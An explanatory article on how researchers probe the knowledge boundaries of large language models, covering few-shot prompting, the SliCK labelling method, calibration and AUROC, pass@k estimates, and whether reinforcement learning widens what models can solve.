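# Knowledge boundaries of large language models: how few-shot probes separate what a model can do from what it cannot

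## What it means for a model to know something

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It learns many facts and skills this way but misses many others. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions or tasks it can handle and those it cannot, under a stated way of asking. The way of asking matters more than it may seem to, as a question about Belize shows.

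Toledo is a district of Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, "What is the capital of Toledo District?" using ten prompts that differed only in the solved examples printed above the question. The model answered "Belmopan", the capital of Belize, under one prompt and "Punta Gorda" under another. It seems harsh to say that the model doesn't know the answer, since hardly anyone would guess Punta Gorda by chance, but saying that it does know is little use to a person who got Belmopan.

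### Ways of asking

The prompts in the Toledo case were few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples, or exemplars, before the question. Each prompt had four exemplars, and each exemplar asked for the capital of some other place and gave the answer. A zero-shot prompt has no exemplars. The terms became standard with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3 and typically gave it between 10 and 100 exemplars. Exemplars change what the model predicts next but do not retrain it, so its internal parameters stay fixed.

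Exemplars in the prompt can change a model's score. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in closed-book form, meaning the model had to answer from memory without search or documents. It got 64.3% right with no exemplars, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. So for at least 6.9% of the questions, whether GPT-3 answered correctly depended on whether the prompt contained exemplars.

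The other choice is how to get an answer out of the model. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time, so a given prompt should always lead to the same answer. Temperature sampling draws the token at random according to these probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model gives "Belmopan" a probability of 0.55 and "Punta Gorda" 0.45. Greedy decoding returns Belmopan every time, while sampling at temperature 1 returns Punta Gorda in about 45 runs out of 100.

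A model can also answer correctly with greedy decoding when most of its sampled answers are wrong. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, gave the small model Qwen2-7B-Instruct a school word problem about missed karate classes. Greedy decoding produced the right answer, 4, while 89% of 128 sampled answers were wrong. But the greedy answer was right only by luck, since its working subtracted a price of six dollars from ten classes. Over the whole set of school problems, the same model scored 83.5% with greedy decoding and an average of 72.0% with sampling.

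Greedy decoding is less available and less exact than textbooks suggest. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature users may set for Anthropic's model. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message showing the same restriction. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services return varying answers even at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces some of this variation to arithmetic, whose results can change with the number of graphics processors and the number of questions they handle at once. Outside researchers who want one fixed answer per prompt are mostly limited to models they can run on their own machines.

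### Facts, skills and tasks

One question can test a fact, such as the capital of Toledo District. A skill, such as long multiplication, is a rule that applies to any number of inputs, most of which nobody has ever written down. In testing, a task is a set of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. For example, a task might test facts with 1,000 trivia questions, giving one point for each exact match, or test a skill with a set of multiplication problems.

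Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and some evidence suggests that the distinction applies to language models too. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two models from the company Cohere. Half of the 80 questions were factual, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and the rest were small mathematical problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical problem almost never did. The influential documents for those problems tended to show how to do that kind of problem, and a document that helped with one slope calculation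 usually helped with others. The study used only easy kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time, so the finding may not extend to harder ones.

One correct answer about Toledo is strong evidence that a model knows that fact, but one correct product is weak evidence that it can multiply. Even a long test can mislead if its items are unusual. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring method that together stand in for some broader ability, with items sampled from a much larger set of possible ones. Its example is the AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. The AIME uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in the paper, 27% used convenience sampling,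 which means taking whatever items were at hand.

### Three definitions of the boundary

Researchers usually say that a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer when asked. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares this convention with stricter definitions from philosophy. A model may complete one sentence about the capital of Germany with "Berlin" and a reworded one with "Hamburg". Its answers may also contradict each other. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. This model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a belief to fit with everything that follows from it, but it does if the belief only has to lead to right answers most of the time. In a survey of about 100 people, Fierro and colleagues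 found that 54% of the philosophers thought current language models know nothing and 11% thought they do know things, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%.

A test cannot wait for that argument to end. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, offer a definition that leaves belief out and uses only probabilities. Take a piece of knowledge k, and let Q be the set of all questions that express it. Let P(a | q) be the probability that the model gives the right answer a to the question q, and choose a threshold ε above 0.5 and no higher than 1. Then k is:

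- *prompt-agnostic* if P(a | q) > ε for every question in Q;
- *unanswerable* if P(a | q) < ε for every question in Q;
- *prompt-sensitive* in all other cases.

The knowledge boundary encloses the prompt-agnostic and the prompt-sensitive knowledge together. A single wording that works is enough to put a fact inside. (A threshold of exactly 1 would leave the prompt-agnostic class empty, since no probability exceeds 1, so in practice ε has to sit a little lower.)

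Any answer with a probability above one half must come out under greedy decoding, because each of its tokens is then more probable than all the alternatives combined. So the Toledo prompt that led to "Belmopan" shows that "Punta Gorda" had a probability of one half or less there, and the fact cannot be prompt-agnostic. The prompt that led to "Punta Gorda" doesn't show that this answer's probability was above one half. An answer can win with a probability of 0.4 if the wrong answers divide the rest among them, and Gekhman and colleagues give no probabilities for this question. On a strict reading, the fact could therefore still be unanswerable. But Yin and colleagues also state their definition in plain words, and that version requires only a correct answer under at least one expression. By that version, the capital of Toledo District is prompt-sensitive knowledge and lies inside the boundary,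 which seems sensible. The "expressions" of Yin and colleagues are paraphrases of a question, whereas the Toledo prompts differ in their exemplars, so "ways of asking" has to be extended to cover both.

Prompt-sensitive knowledge can be a substantial share of what a model knows. On one collection of facts, LLaMA2 answered 34% of questions correctly when Yin and colleagues picked one wording of each at random, and 55% when they counted a right answer to any of the available wordings. They also built a method that searches for wordings more likely to get a right answer.

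Nobody can check a condition that begins "for every question in Q", because that would mean trying every wording of a question. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024), a survey of the field, therefore separates the full set of wordings from the handful that a researcher actually tries, and defines three boundaries, each inside the next. The *outward* boundary encloses what the model gets right under every wording tried. The *parametric* boundary encloses whatever is stored in the model, meaning that at least one wording, tried or not, would bring it out. The *universal* boundary encloses everything that people know and can put as a question with an answer.

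These boundaries define four classes of knowledge. *Prompt-agnostic known* knowledge passes the threshold under every wording tried. *Prompt-sensitive known* knowledge fails under at least one of those wordings but passes under some wording, as in the Toledo example. *Model-specific unknown* knowledge is known to people, but no wording will elicit it from this particular model. *Model-agnostic unknown* knowledge is not known to people either, so no question with a correct answer exists to test it. The scheme has no class for something a model finds out before any person does, though Li and colleagues concede that such cases may exist. They also decline to define a single "piece" of knowledge.

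A behavioural test, which looks at a model's answers and not its internal workings, can settle only the outward boundary. Its evidence about the parametric boundary is one-sided. A reliable right answer under one wording shows that the model has stored the fact, but wrong answers under fifty wordings don't show that it hasn't, because another wording might have worked. Gekhman and colleagues grade facts by how often repeated few-shot prompts produce the right answer. When they asked PaLM 2-S where Benedict is, it never answered correctly with Hubbard County. The location of Benedict is therefore a candidate for model-specific unknown knowledge, but no number of further failures could confirm that it belongs there. Some later work drops the finer classes. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) divides questions into those a model can answer confidently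 and those it cannot.

### Confidence, and why the line matters

A person who asks a model about Toledo usually has no correct answer to compare with the model's. A confidence score given with the answer would help by showing how far to trust it. Such a score can be good or bad in two separate ways, which five invented questions can illustrate.

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Lowered by 0.3 | Same for all |
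|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | right | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches results. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given a confidence of 0.7 are right. *Overconfidence* is a cruder measure, the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. In the first column of scores, the average is 0.7 but only 40% of the answers are right, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

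*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so a value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The table has two right and three wrong answers, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in five of them (the exception is question 3, which scores lower than question 2), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

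Lowering every score by 0.3 removes the overconfidence but does not change AUROC, because the order of the scores stays the same. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about scores that all rise together. In the last column, every score is 0.4, which is perfectly calibrated because 40% of the answers are right. But identical scores are useless for deciding which answers to believe, and their AUROC is 0.5 because ties count as half.

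A developer who wants to withhold wrong answers therefore needs a high AUROC above all. In the first column, the only cutoff that excludes the wrong answer to question 2 also discards the right answer to question 3, which is half of the model's correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that AUROC on factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. They argue that most recent gains in factual accuracy came from storing more facts, and that models have improved much less at telling what they know from what they don't. A model with a search tool needs the same ability to decide when to look something up.

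Calibration matters more for whole tasks, where a wrong guess about the boundary wastes time or money. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models coding jobs that paid one dollar for success and took one dollar for failure, so a job was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above one half. They arranged the jobs so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. An overconfident model takes jobs it should refuse, even if it ranks them correctly by its chance of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured the size of this error on command-line jobs by asking each model for its chance of success before it started. The forecasts of GLM-5.2, a large model,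 were 13 percentage points too high, and those of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B were 38 points too high. If a developer uses such forecasts to decide when the small model should hand a job to a stronger one, the small model will keep many jobs that it cannot do.

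## Sorting questions into known and unknown by repeated few-shot prompts

The question about Toledo District was one of more than 90,000 that Gekhman and colleagues put to PaLM 2-S. They were studying fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it get wrong some facts it used to know. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result with newer models. To measure the effect, Gekhman and colleagues first had to decide which answers PaLM 2-S already knew. They named their procedure SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge.

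### How SliCK labels a question

The questions came from EntityQuestions, which was built from the public database Wikidata. Each fact links a subject to an object by a relation, such as "capital of" or "married to", and all questions about one relation have the same form. Gekhman and colleagues dropped any question with more than one correct answer. PaLM 2-S was a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so the exemplars also had to show it what an answer should look like, and four were enough for that.

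One of the questions was "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?", to which the dataset's answer is "journalist". SliCK has five steps:

1. Draw ten random sets of four exemplars, all about the same relation as the question. One occupation prompt in the paper names a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician. The same ten sets serve for every question about occupations.
2. Put each set above the question and take the greedy answer. The ten greedy answers about McGrew included "film director" and "actor" but never "journalist".
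3. Sample 16 more answers from each prompt at a temperature of 0.5, drawing each token from the 40 most probable. The 160 sampled answers about McGrew included "musician" and, at least once, "journalist".
4. Mark each of the 170 answers right if it matches the dataset's answer exactly, and wrong otherwise.
5. Work out P(Correct), the estimated share of right answers, once for the greedy answers and once for the sampled ones.

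The greedy P(Correct) for McGrew is 0 out of 10. The paper doesn't give the sampled count, but three right answers, for example, would make the sampled P(Correct) 3/160, or about 0.02. The label doesn't depend on the exact value, only on whether the model was right always, sometimes or never.

| Label | Greedy answers right | Sampled answers right | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all 10 | any number | 24% |
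| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least 1 | 17% |
| Unknown | none | none | 36% |

McGrew's occupation is therefore WeaklyKnown. The capital of Toledo District is MaybeKnown, and the location of Benedict is Unknown. Every label except Unknown counts as known, so the test classed 64% of the answers as known to PaLM 2-S. For more than a quarter of those, the model never gave the right answer under greedy decoding.

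The labelling took more than 15 million runs of the model. Gekhman and colleagues give this as the main reason they studied only one model.

### Do the labels hold up?

Nobody has a list of what PaLM 2-S knows, so Gekhman and colleagues could not check the labels directly. Instead, they fine-tuned the model on five mixes of questions and tested how well it answered separate questions with each label. They tested each version twice, once at its best point in training and once after 50 passes through the training data. The training and test questions had no subjects or answers in common, so fine-tuning could not have taught the model the test answers.

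Across these ten tests, the model correctly answered 0.4% to 3.2% of the Unknown questions, 7% to 17% of the WeaklyKnown ones and 37% to 70% of the MaybeKnown ones. On HighlyKnown questions it scored at least 95% in eight tests. It scored 73.5% and 55.8% in the other two, after 50 passes through training sets made up entirely of WeaklyKnown or Unknown questions had damaged its earlier knowledge. These results are good evidence for the order of the labels, particularly since the fine-tuned model answered without exemplars. They are weaker support for calling WeaklyKnown facts known, since the model got at least 83% of them wrong in every test.

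On the same check, SliCK looks better than a method that needs less compute and is based on P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a stated answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues showed PaLM 2-S each question with its correct answer and treated the fact as unknown if P(True) fell below a threshold. When they set the threshold so that both methods marked the same share of questions unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the questions P(True) marked unknown than of those SliCK did. They call this comparison preliminary. Their P(True) prompt also had no exemplars, which may have put a base model at a disadvantage.

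Using fewer than ten prompts also gave a worse split, because the model could answer more of the questions labeled Unknown. This is partly because fewer prompts produce fewer samples. If a fact comes out in 1% of samples, 16 samples from a single prompt will miss it 85% of the time, while 160 samples will miss it only 20% of the time.

This check can't detect errors caused by exact matching, because the labels and the final test both use it. Benedict is in Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota, but the answer "Minnesota" would have been marked wrong. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed to match and judged that 90 were wrong. Six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were either more specific or less specific than the dataset's answer.

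Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a much bigger loss. Depending on the relation, exact matching caught only 19% to 40% of the answers that a second language model judged to mean the same as the reference. Their prompts had no exemplars showing the dataset's style, so SliCK probably loses fewer right answers. SliCK also needs only one exact match in 170 answers to avoid a false Unknown, though a single correct greedy answer worded differently from the reference is enough to turn HighlyKnown into MaybeKnown.

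### When one right answer is enough

Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model must have some association with a fact if it sometimes produces the right answer. But it could also be guessing. Suppose that PaLM 2-S has never come across Scott McGrew. It can still tell from the exemplars that it should name an occupation, and "journalist" is a common one. If each sample has a 1% chance of hitting on it, the chance of at least one hit in 160 independent samples is

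1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.80.

So about 80% of truly unknown questions of this kind would end up labelled known. The same calculation applies to a fact that the model holds but recalls in only 1% of samples, and SliCK cannot distinguish the two cases. At a 0.1% chance per sample, 15% of unknown questions would still be labelled known by luck.

PaLM 2-S can't typically have had a 1% chance per sample of guessing an answer it didn't know, though. At that rate, only a fifth of the questions the model didn't know would have been labelled Unknown. Since 36% of the dataset got that label, the questions it didn't know would add up to 180% of the dataset. Assuming that every WeaklyKnown label was due to luck gives a rough ceiling on the chance of a correct guess. The model would then have guessed 17 of every 53 questions it didn't know, which implies a chance of about 0.24% per sample if all questions are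 equally easy to guess. The ceiling would be higher if some greedy answers were lucky too, since those questions would be among the MaybeKnown.

The low temperature helps here by making lucky guesses less likely. Sampling at 0.5 squares each token's probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a one-word guess that was 1/40 as likely as the model's top answer becomes 1/1,600 as likely. Unfortunately, this suppresses weakly known answers just as much as lucky guesses.

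Lucky guesses are also unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. A model that defaults to "actor" on unknown questions about occupation will be right only when the person is an actor. If a tenth of the unknown questions had a 10% chance of a correct guess per sample and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but only that tenth would get the wrong label.

Lucky guesses affect the known side of the split much more than the unknown side. One moves a question out of the Unknown group but doesn't affect the questions that remain there. A researcher who needs facts that a model lacks can therefore tolerate many lucky guesses, while one who needs facts that it has should use only HighlyKnown questions. Even that group may include some of them, because a model could give a default guess such as "actor" as its greedy answer under all ten prompts.

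### Why hard-to-guess relations matter

A lucky guess is much more likely for some relations than for others. *Inside-Out* treats a relation as easy to guess if it has few possible answers and the same answer can be right for many subjects. Occupations and countries meet both conditions, but spouses meet neither, because there are billions of candidates and each is normally right for only one person. The table applies this classification to the labels that PaLM 2-S received.

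| Relation | Easy to guess? | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a place | yes | 56% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| Capital | yes | 61% | 24% | 7% | 8% |
| Musician's genre | yes | 3% | 45% | 25% | 26% |
| Spouse | no | 22% | 20% | 15% | 44% |
| Record label | no | 3% | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Author | no | 30% | 20% | 12% | 38% |
| Manufacturer | no | 30% | 28% | 19% | 23% |

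A low Unknown share can result from knowledge as well as from guessing. The model may have learned more about countries than about marriages, and the HighlyKnown column suggests that it did. Genres and record labels make a better comparison, because only 3% of the questions in each are HighlyKnown. Yet the Unknown share is half as large for genres as for record labels, and 45% of the genre questions are MaybeKnown. The model would produce this pattern if it often guessed "rock" or "jazz" and was often right, but it could also have learned roughly what style many musicians play.

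A model can also get an answer right by using a shortcut, without knowing the fact or guessing blindly. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) examined facts that counted as known to GPT-2 XL, an older model. For 510 of them, the right answer may have come from a shortcut. The wording of the prompt favoured that answer in 335 cases, the subject's name suggested it in 155, and both were true in 20. About 478 facts looked like real recall. Naming the right country for a village with a Polish-sounding name is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than naming the right author of an obscure novel.

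Where guessing is hard, luck does seem to be rare. *Inside-Out* used only spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and took 1,000 sampled answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. If each sample had carried a 1% chance of a lucky hit, only about one question in 23,000 would have gone without a right answer. (The models may still have stored some of these facts, because for 9% of the questions their internal workings ranked the right answer first although they never produced it.)

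The choice of relations also changes the share of questions in each category. Kaplan and colleagues ran SliCK on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 20 prompts of three exemplars each. They kept four relations, partly because more than 30% of the questions in each were HighlyKnown, and all four count as easy to guess. Qwen's questions were 47% HighlyKnown, 32% MaybeKnown, 5% WeaklyKnown and 16% Unknown. On test questions about the same four relations, the shares for PaLM 2-S are 60%, 25%, 7% and 8%. Its Unknown share falls from 36% to 8% when only these relations are counted, so comparing Qwen's results with the original PaLM 2-S figures makes the small model look better informed than PaLM 2-S.

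The classification is only approximate. *Inside-Out* counts about 200 possible capitals, but EntityQuestions also covers districts such as Toledo, whose capitals are much harder to guess. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of the capital questions were Unknown, compared with 8% to 11% for the other three relations.

### Cheaper and stricter rules

The probe that needs the least computation runs the model once per question instead of 170 times, and calls the fact known if the greedy answer is right. *Inside-Out* uses this probe to collect questions that a model probably knows. On PaLM 2-S, it would mark every HighlyKnown question known and every WeaklyKnown one unknown. A MaybeKnown question could get either label, depending on which of the ten prompts the researcher used. The known share would be between 24% and 47%, compared with 64% under SliCK.

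*When to Trust Context* (2025) describes a method that draws 32 samples per question, at a temperature of 0.5 and with four random exemplars, and labels each fact by the share of correct samples. In its example, a model named St. Louis as the host of the 1904 Olympics in 28 of 32 samples, which made the fact Highly-Known, while 6 correct samples would make a fact Weakly-Known. SliCK has similar labels but defines them differently. It uses only greedy answers to label a fact HighlyKnown, and a fact that appears in 6 of 32 samples could well be MaybeKnown if it also appears among the greedy answers.

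Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, dropped the sampling. (LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged.) They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 21,036 questions built from DBpedia, another public database. Each question appeared in ten prompts with four exemplars each, and the model gave one answer per prompt. A fact is HighlyKnown if all ten answers are right, MaybeKnown if only some are and Unknown if none are. By this measure, 2,732 facts were HighlyKnown, 3,931 were MaybeKnown and 14,373 (68%) were Unknown.

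Without sampled answers there is no WeaklyKnown class, so facts that only sampling would bring out are counted as Unknown. For PaLM 2-S, this change alone would raise the Unknown share from 36% to 53%. The exemplars also came from TriviaQA rather than from questions about the same relation, so they gave the model less help with the expected kind of answer. However, Pletenev and colleagues accepted any response that contained the right answer or one of its listed aliases, which tends to lower the Unknown share. This credits many paraphrases, but it can also credit a response that names several candidates.

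Refusals also cause errors in this split. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, declined to answer in about 15% of cases, for instance by saying it couldn't find any information. These refusals counted as failures, although a model may decline a question it could have answered correctly. After Pletenev and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one unknown and one known fact, four other questions moved from Unknown to HighlyKnown, three of which it had previously refused. Four questions are too few to estimate how often the model refuses questions it could answer.

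*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) labels each claim in the answers of a chatbot training set as known or unknown to the model under test. A helper model, gpt-5-mini, writes five differently worded questions about each claim, and the model under test answers each question twice at a temperature of 0.5. The helper then judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. Because a single supporting answer could be luck, a claim counts as known only if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.

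Qwen3-4B-Base passed the probe on 79.4% of the claims that depended on knowledge. That figure can't be compared with SliCK's 64%, because these claims come from ordinary chat answers and include things like the form of a haiku.

The next table shows how much luck can affect each rule, assuming each answer has an independent 1% chance of being right by accident.

| Probe | Answers per item | Least that counts as known | Known by luck alone |
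|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 1 | 1 right | 1% |
| Pletenev and colleagues | 10 | 1 right | 10% |
| *When to Trust Context* | 32 | 1 right | 28% |
| SliCK | 170 | 1 right | 80% (160 samples only) |
| Becker and colleagues | 10 | 2 of 5 questions | 0.4% at most |

The last figure is low because two answers to one question have only a 2% chance of including a correct guess, and this has to happen for two separate questions. But a fact that the model knows and recalls once in 100 tries would fail the test as often as one it guesses at that rate. The test also takes more computation than generating the ten answers, since the helper model has to write the questions and judge the replies.

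### Searching for the boundary without an answer key

All of these probes start from a supplied list of questions or claims. Wang and Lu's Knowledge Boundary Discovery generates its own questions and needs no reference answers. A questioner model, GLM-4-9B, asks a smaller target model, such as ChatGLM3-6B, a question and uses the reply to choose the next one. The questioner learns by reinforcement learning, trying things out and repeating what earns a reward.

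The reward depends on entropy, a measure of how widely the target model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. If P(w) is the probability of token w, the entropy is

E = −Σ P(w) log P(w),

which is zero when the model is certain of one token and grows as more tokens become plausible. The questioner's reward is the absolute change in entropy from one reply to the next, so it earns most by moving between a question that leaves the target model confident and one that leaves it unsure. Wang and Lu count a question as within the boundary if the entropy is 40 or less and beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 replies fell in between.

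The search takes a lot of computation. One comparison ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 50 rounds each, and every round required a new question and a reply. The search also requires the target model's token probabilities, which some commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude models, did not expose when *When to Trust Context* was published.

Entropy did reasonably well as a signal of confidence. Wang and Lu compared it with seven other measures on three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on the answerable questions with the share of unanswerable questions it flagged. Entropy scored 67 to 70, and the best alternative on each collection scored 62 to 63. A model that answered every question, and got all the answerable ones right, would score 50.

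It is much less clear that the method finds the limits of a model's knowledge. The published examples of questions beyond the boundary include "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" and "Are there limits to human creativity?" A model could answer both well, and neither has a single right answer that the model could fail to know. Reply length may be part of the problem. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, the entropy of one token can't be more than 16 bits, so values around 200 are presumably totals over a whole reply. An open question tends to get a long reply, which would have a high total even if the model were fairly sure of each word.

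Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is right. Wang and Lu list a question about which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War as within the boundary, but there were several such wars, and they ended with different treaties. If a model wrongly answered "Belmopan" with near certainty when asked for the capital of Toledo District, that question would also count as within its knowledge boundary.

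## Deciding whether a model can do a whole task

SliCK labels a single question by whether the model ever produces one particular answer. A model usually gets some of a task's items right and others wrong, so a label for the whole task has to come from the total score. To turn that score into "can" or "cannot", a researcher has to work out what score guessing would produce and then choose a cut-off.

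### Scores, chance and cut-offs

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each and gets 34 right. Random guessing would get 25 right on average, which is the chance level, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3. The model's score is about two standard deviations above chance. Random guessing would get 34 or more right 2.8% of the time, so many researchers would accept this score as evidence that the model is doing more than guessing.

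The same cut-off works badly on a large collection of tasks, such as BIG-bench. A model that guessed every answer on 134 tasks would still pass three or four of them on average. Raising the cut-off to 41 reduces the chance of any false pass to about 4%, but a model that knew 12 of the 100 answers and guessed the rest would then fail more than nine times in ten.

That second model would score 34 on average, because a quarter of its 88 guesses would be right. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the share it knows is

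share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which here is (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12. With only 100 questions the estimate is rough, and the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. It also depends on the assumption about guessing. A model that could rule out one wrong option on every question, and guessed among the other three, would average 33 without knowing a single answer.

A longer test can show whether a model beats chance, but not whether it can do the task. A score of 34% on 1,000 questions is more than six standard deviations above chance, yet about two-thirds of the answers are wrong. The success rate that counts as "can do" has to depend on how the model will be used. For the coding jobs that Barkan and colleagues offered, the cut-off was 50%. A developer who can easily check answers might accept a much lower rate and let the model try again.

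### How much a run of failures shows

If the model has to write a program or a proof, the chance level is close to zero. One success is then strong evidence, but failures are weak evidence. A model with a true success rate p fails in all of n independent tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures leave reasonably open, known as the 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

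| Tries without a success | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |

These figures assume independent tries at the task. Repeated samples from one prompt aren't independent, because the prompt's wording affects them all. Suppose that half of all reasonable prompts lead to the right answer 40% of the time and the other half never do, so the success rate across prompts is 20%. A researcher who draws 100 samples from a single prompt has a 50% chance of picking one that never works, and would then wrongly conclude that the rate is below 3%. If the researcher instead drew one sample from each of ten different prompts, all ten would fail only 11% of the time. SliCK takes its 160 samples from ten prompts, so they provide less information than 160 independent tries would.

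### "Can ever do" and "usually does"

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p per sample, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures what a model usually does, and using a large k comes closer to measuring what it can ever do.

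Drawing just k samples and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard formula that draws n samples, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no right answer. With one right answer in ten samples, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. The simpler formula, with c/n in place of p, gives 0.41, and its estimates are too low on average. The formula with C is unbiased, so its errors average out to zero. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

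When k equals n, one right answer in hundreds of samples earns full credit, so luck becomes a serious problem again. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per AIME problem, and that many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore removed the problems a model could occasionally get right without working, which left 18 of 30. They also read the working on the hardest problems the untrained model had solved. Of the six with clear working, five had at least one sound solution.

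"Can ever do" also needs a limit on the number of tries. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited resampling. But *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. With unlimited tries, then, any model could solve every problem that has an answer. The definition can distinguish between models only if it sets a limit, such as 256 tries.

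### Does reinforcement learning widen the boundary?

Developers improve models at mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. After training, the model usually scores much higher when given one try per problem. It may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just have become more likely to find solutions it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. If training only sharpened the model, the boundary between problems it can and cannot solve in many tries would not move.

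Yue and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. After 450 training steps, pass@1 had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Coding, where guesses almost never pass the unit tests, gave a similar result. In one published range of problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training adds no new ways of reasoning. By contrast, training a model on solutions written by a stronger one raised its scores at every number of tries.

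Yue and colleagues left exemplars out of both models' prompts to test the models in the same way. Exemplars would probably have helped the base model more, since it often gave badly formatted or meaningless answers without them. The comparison may therefore understate what the base model could do.

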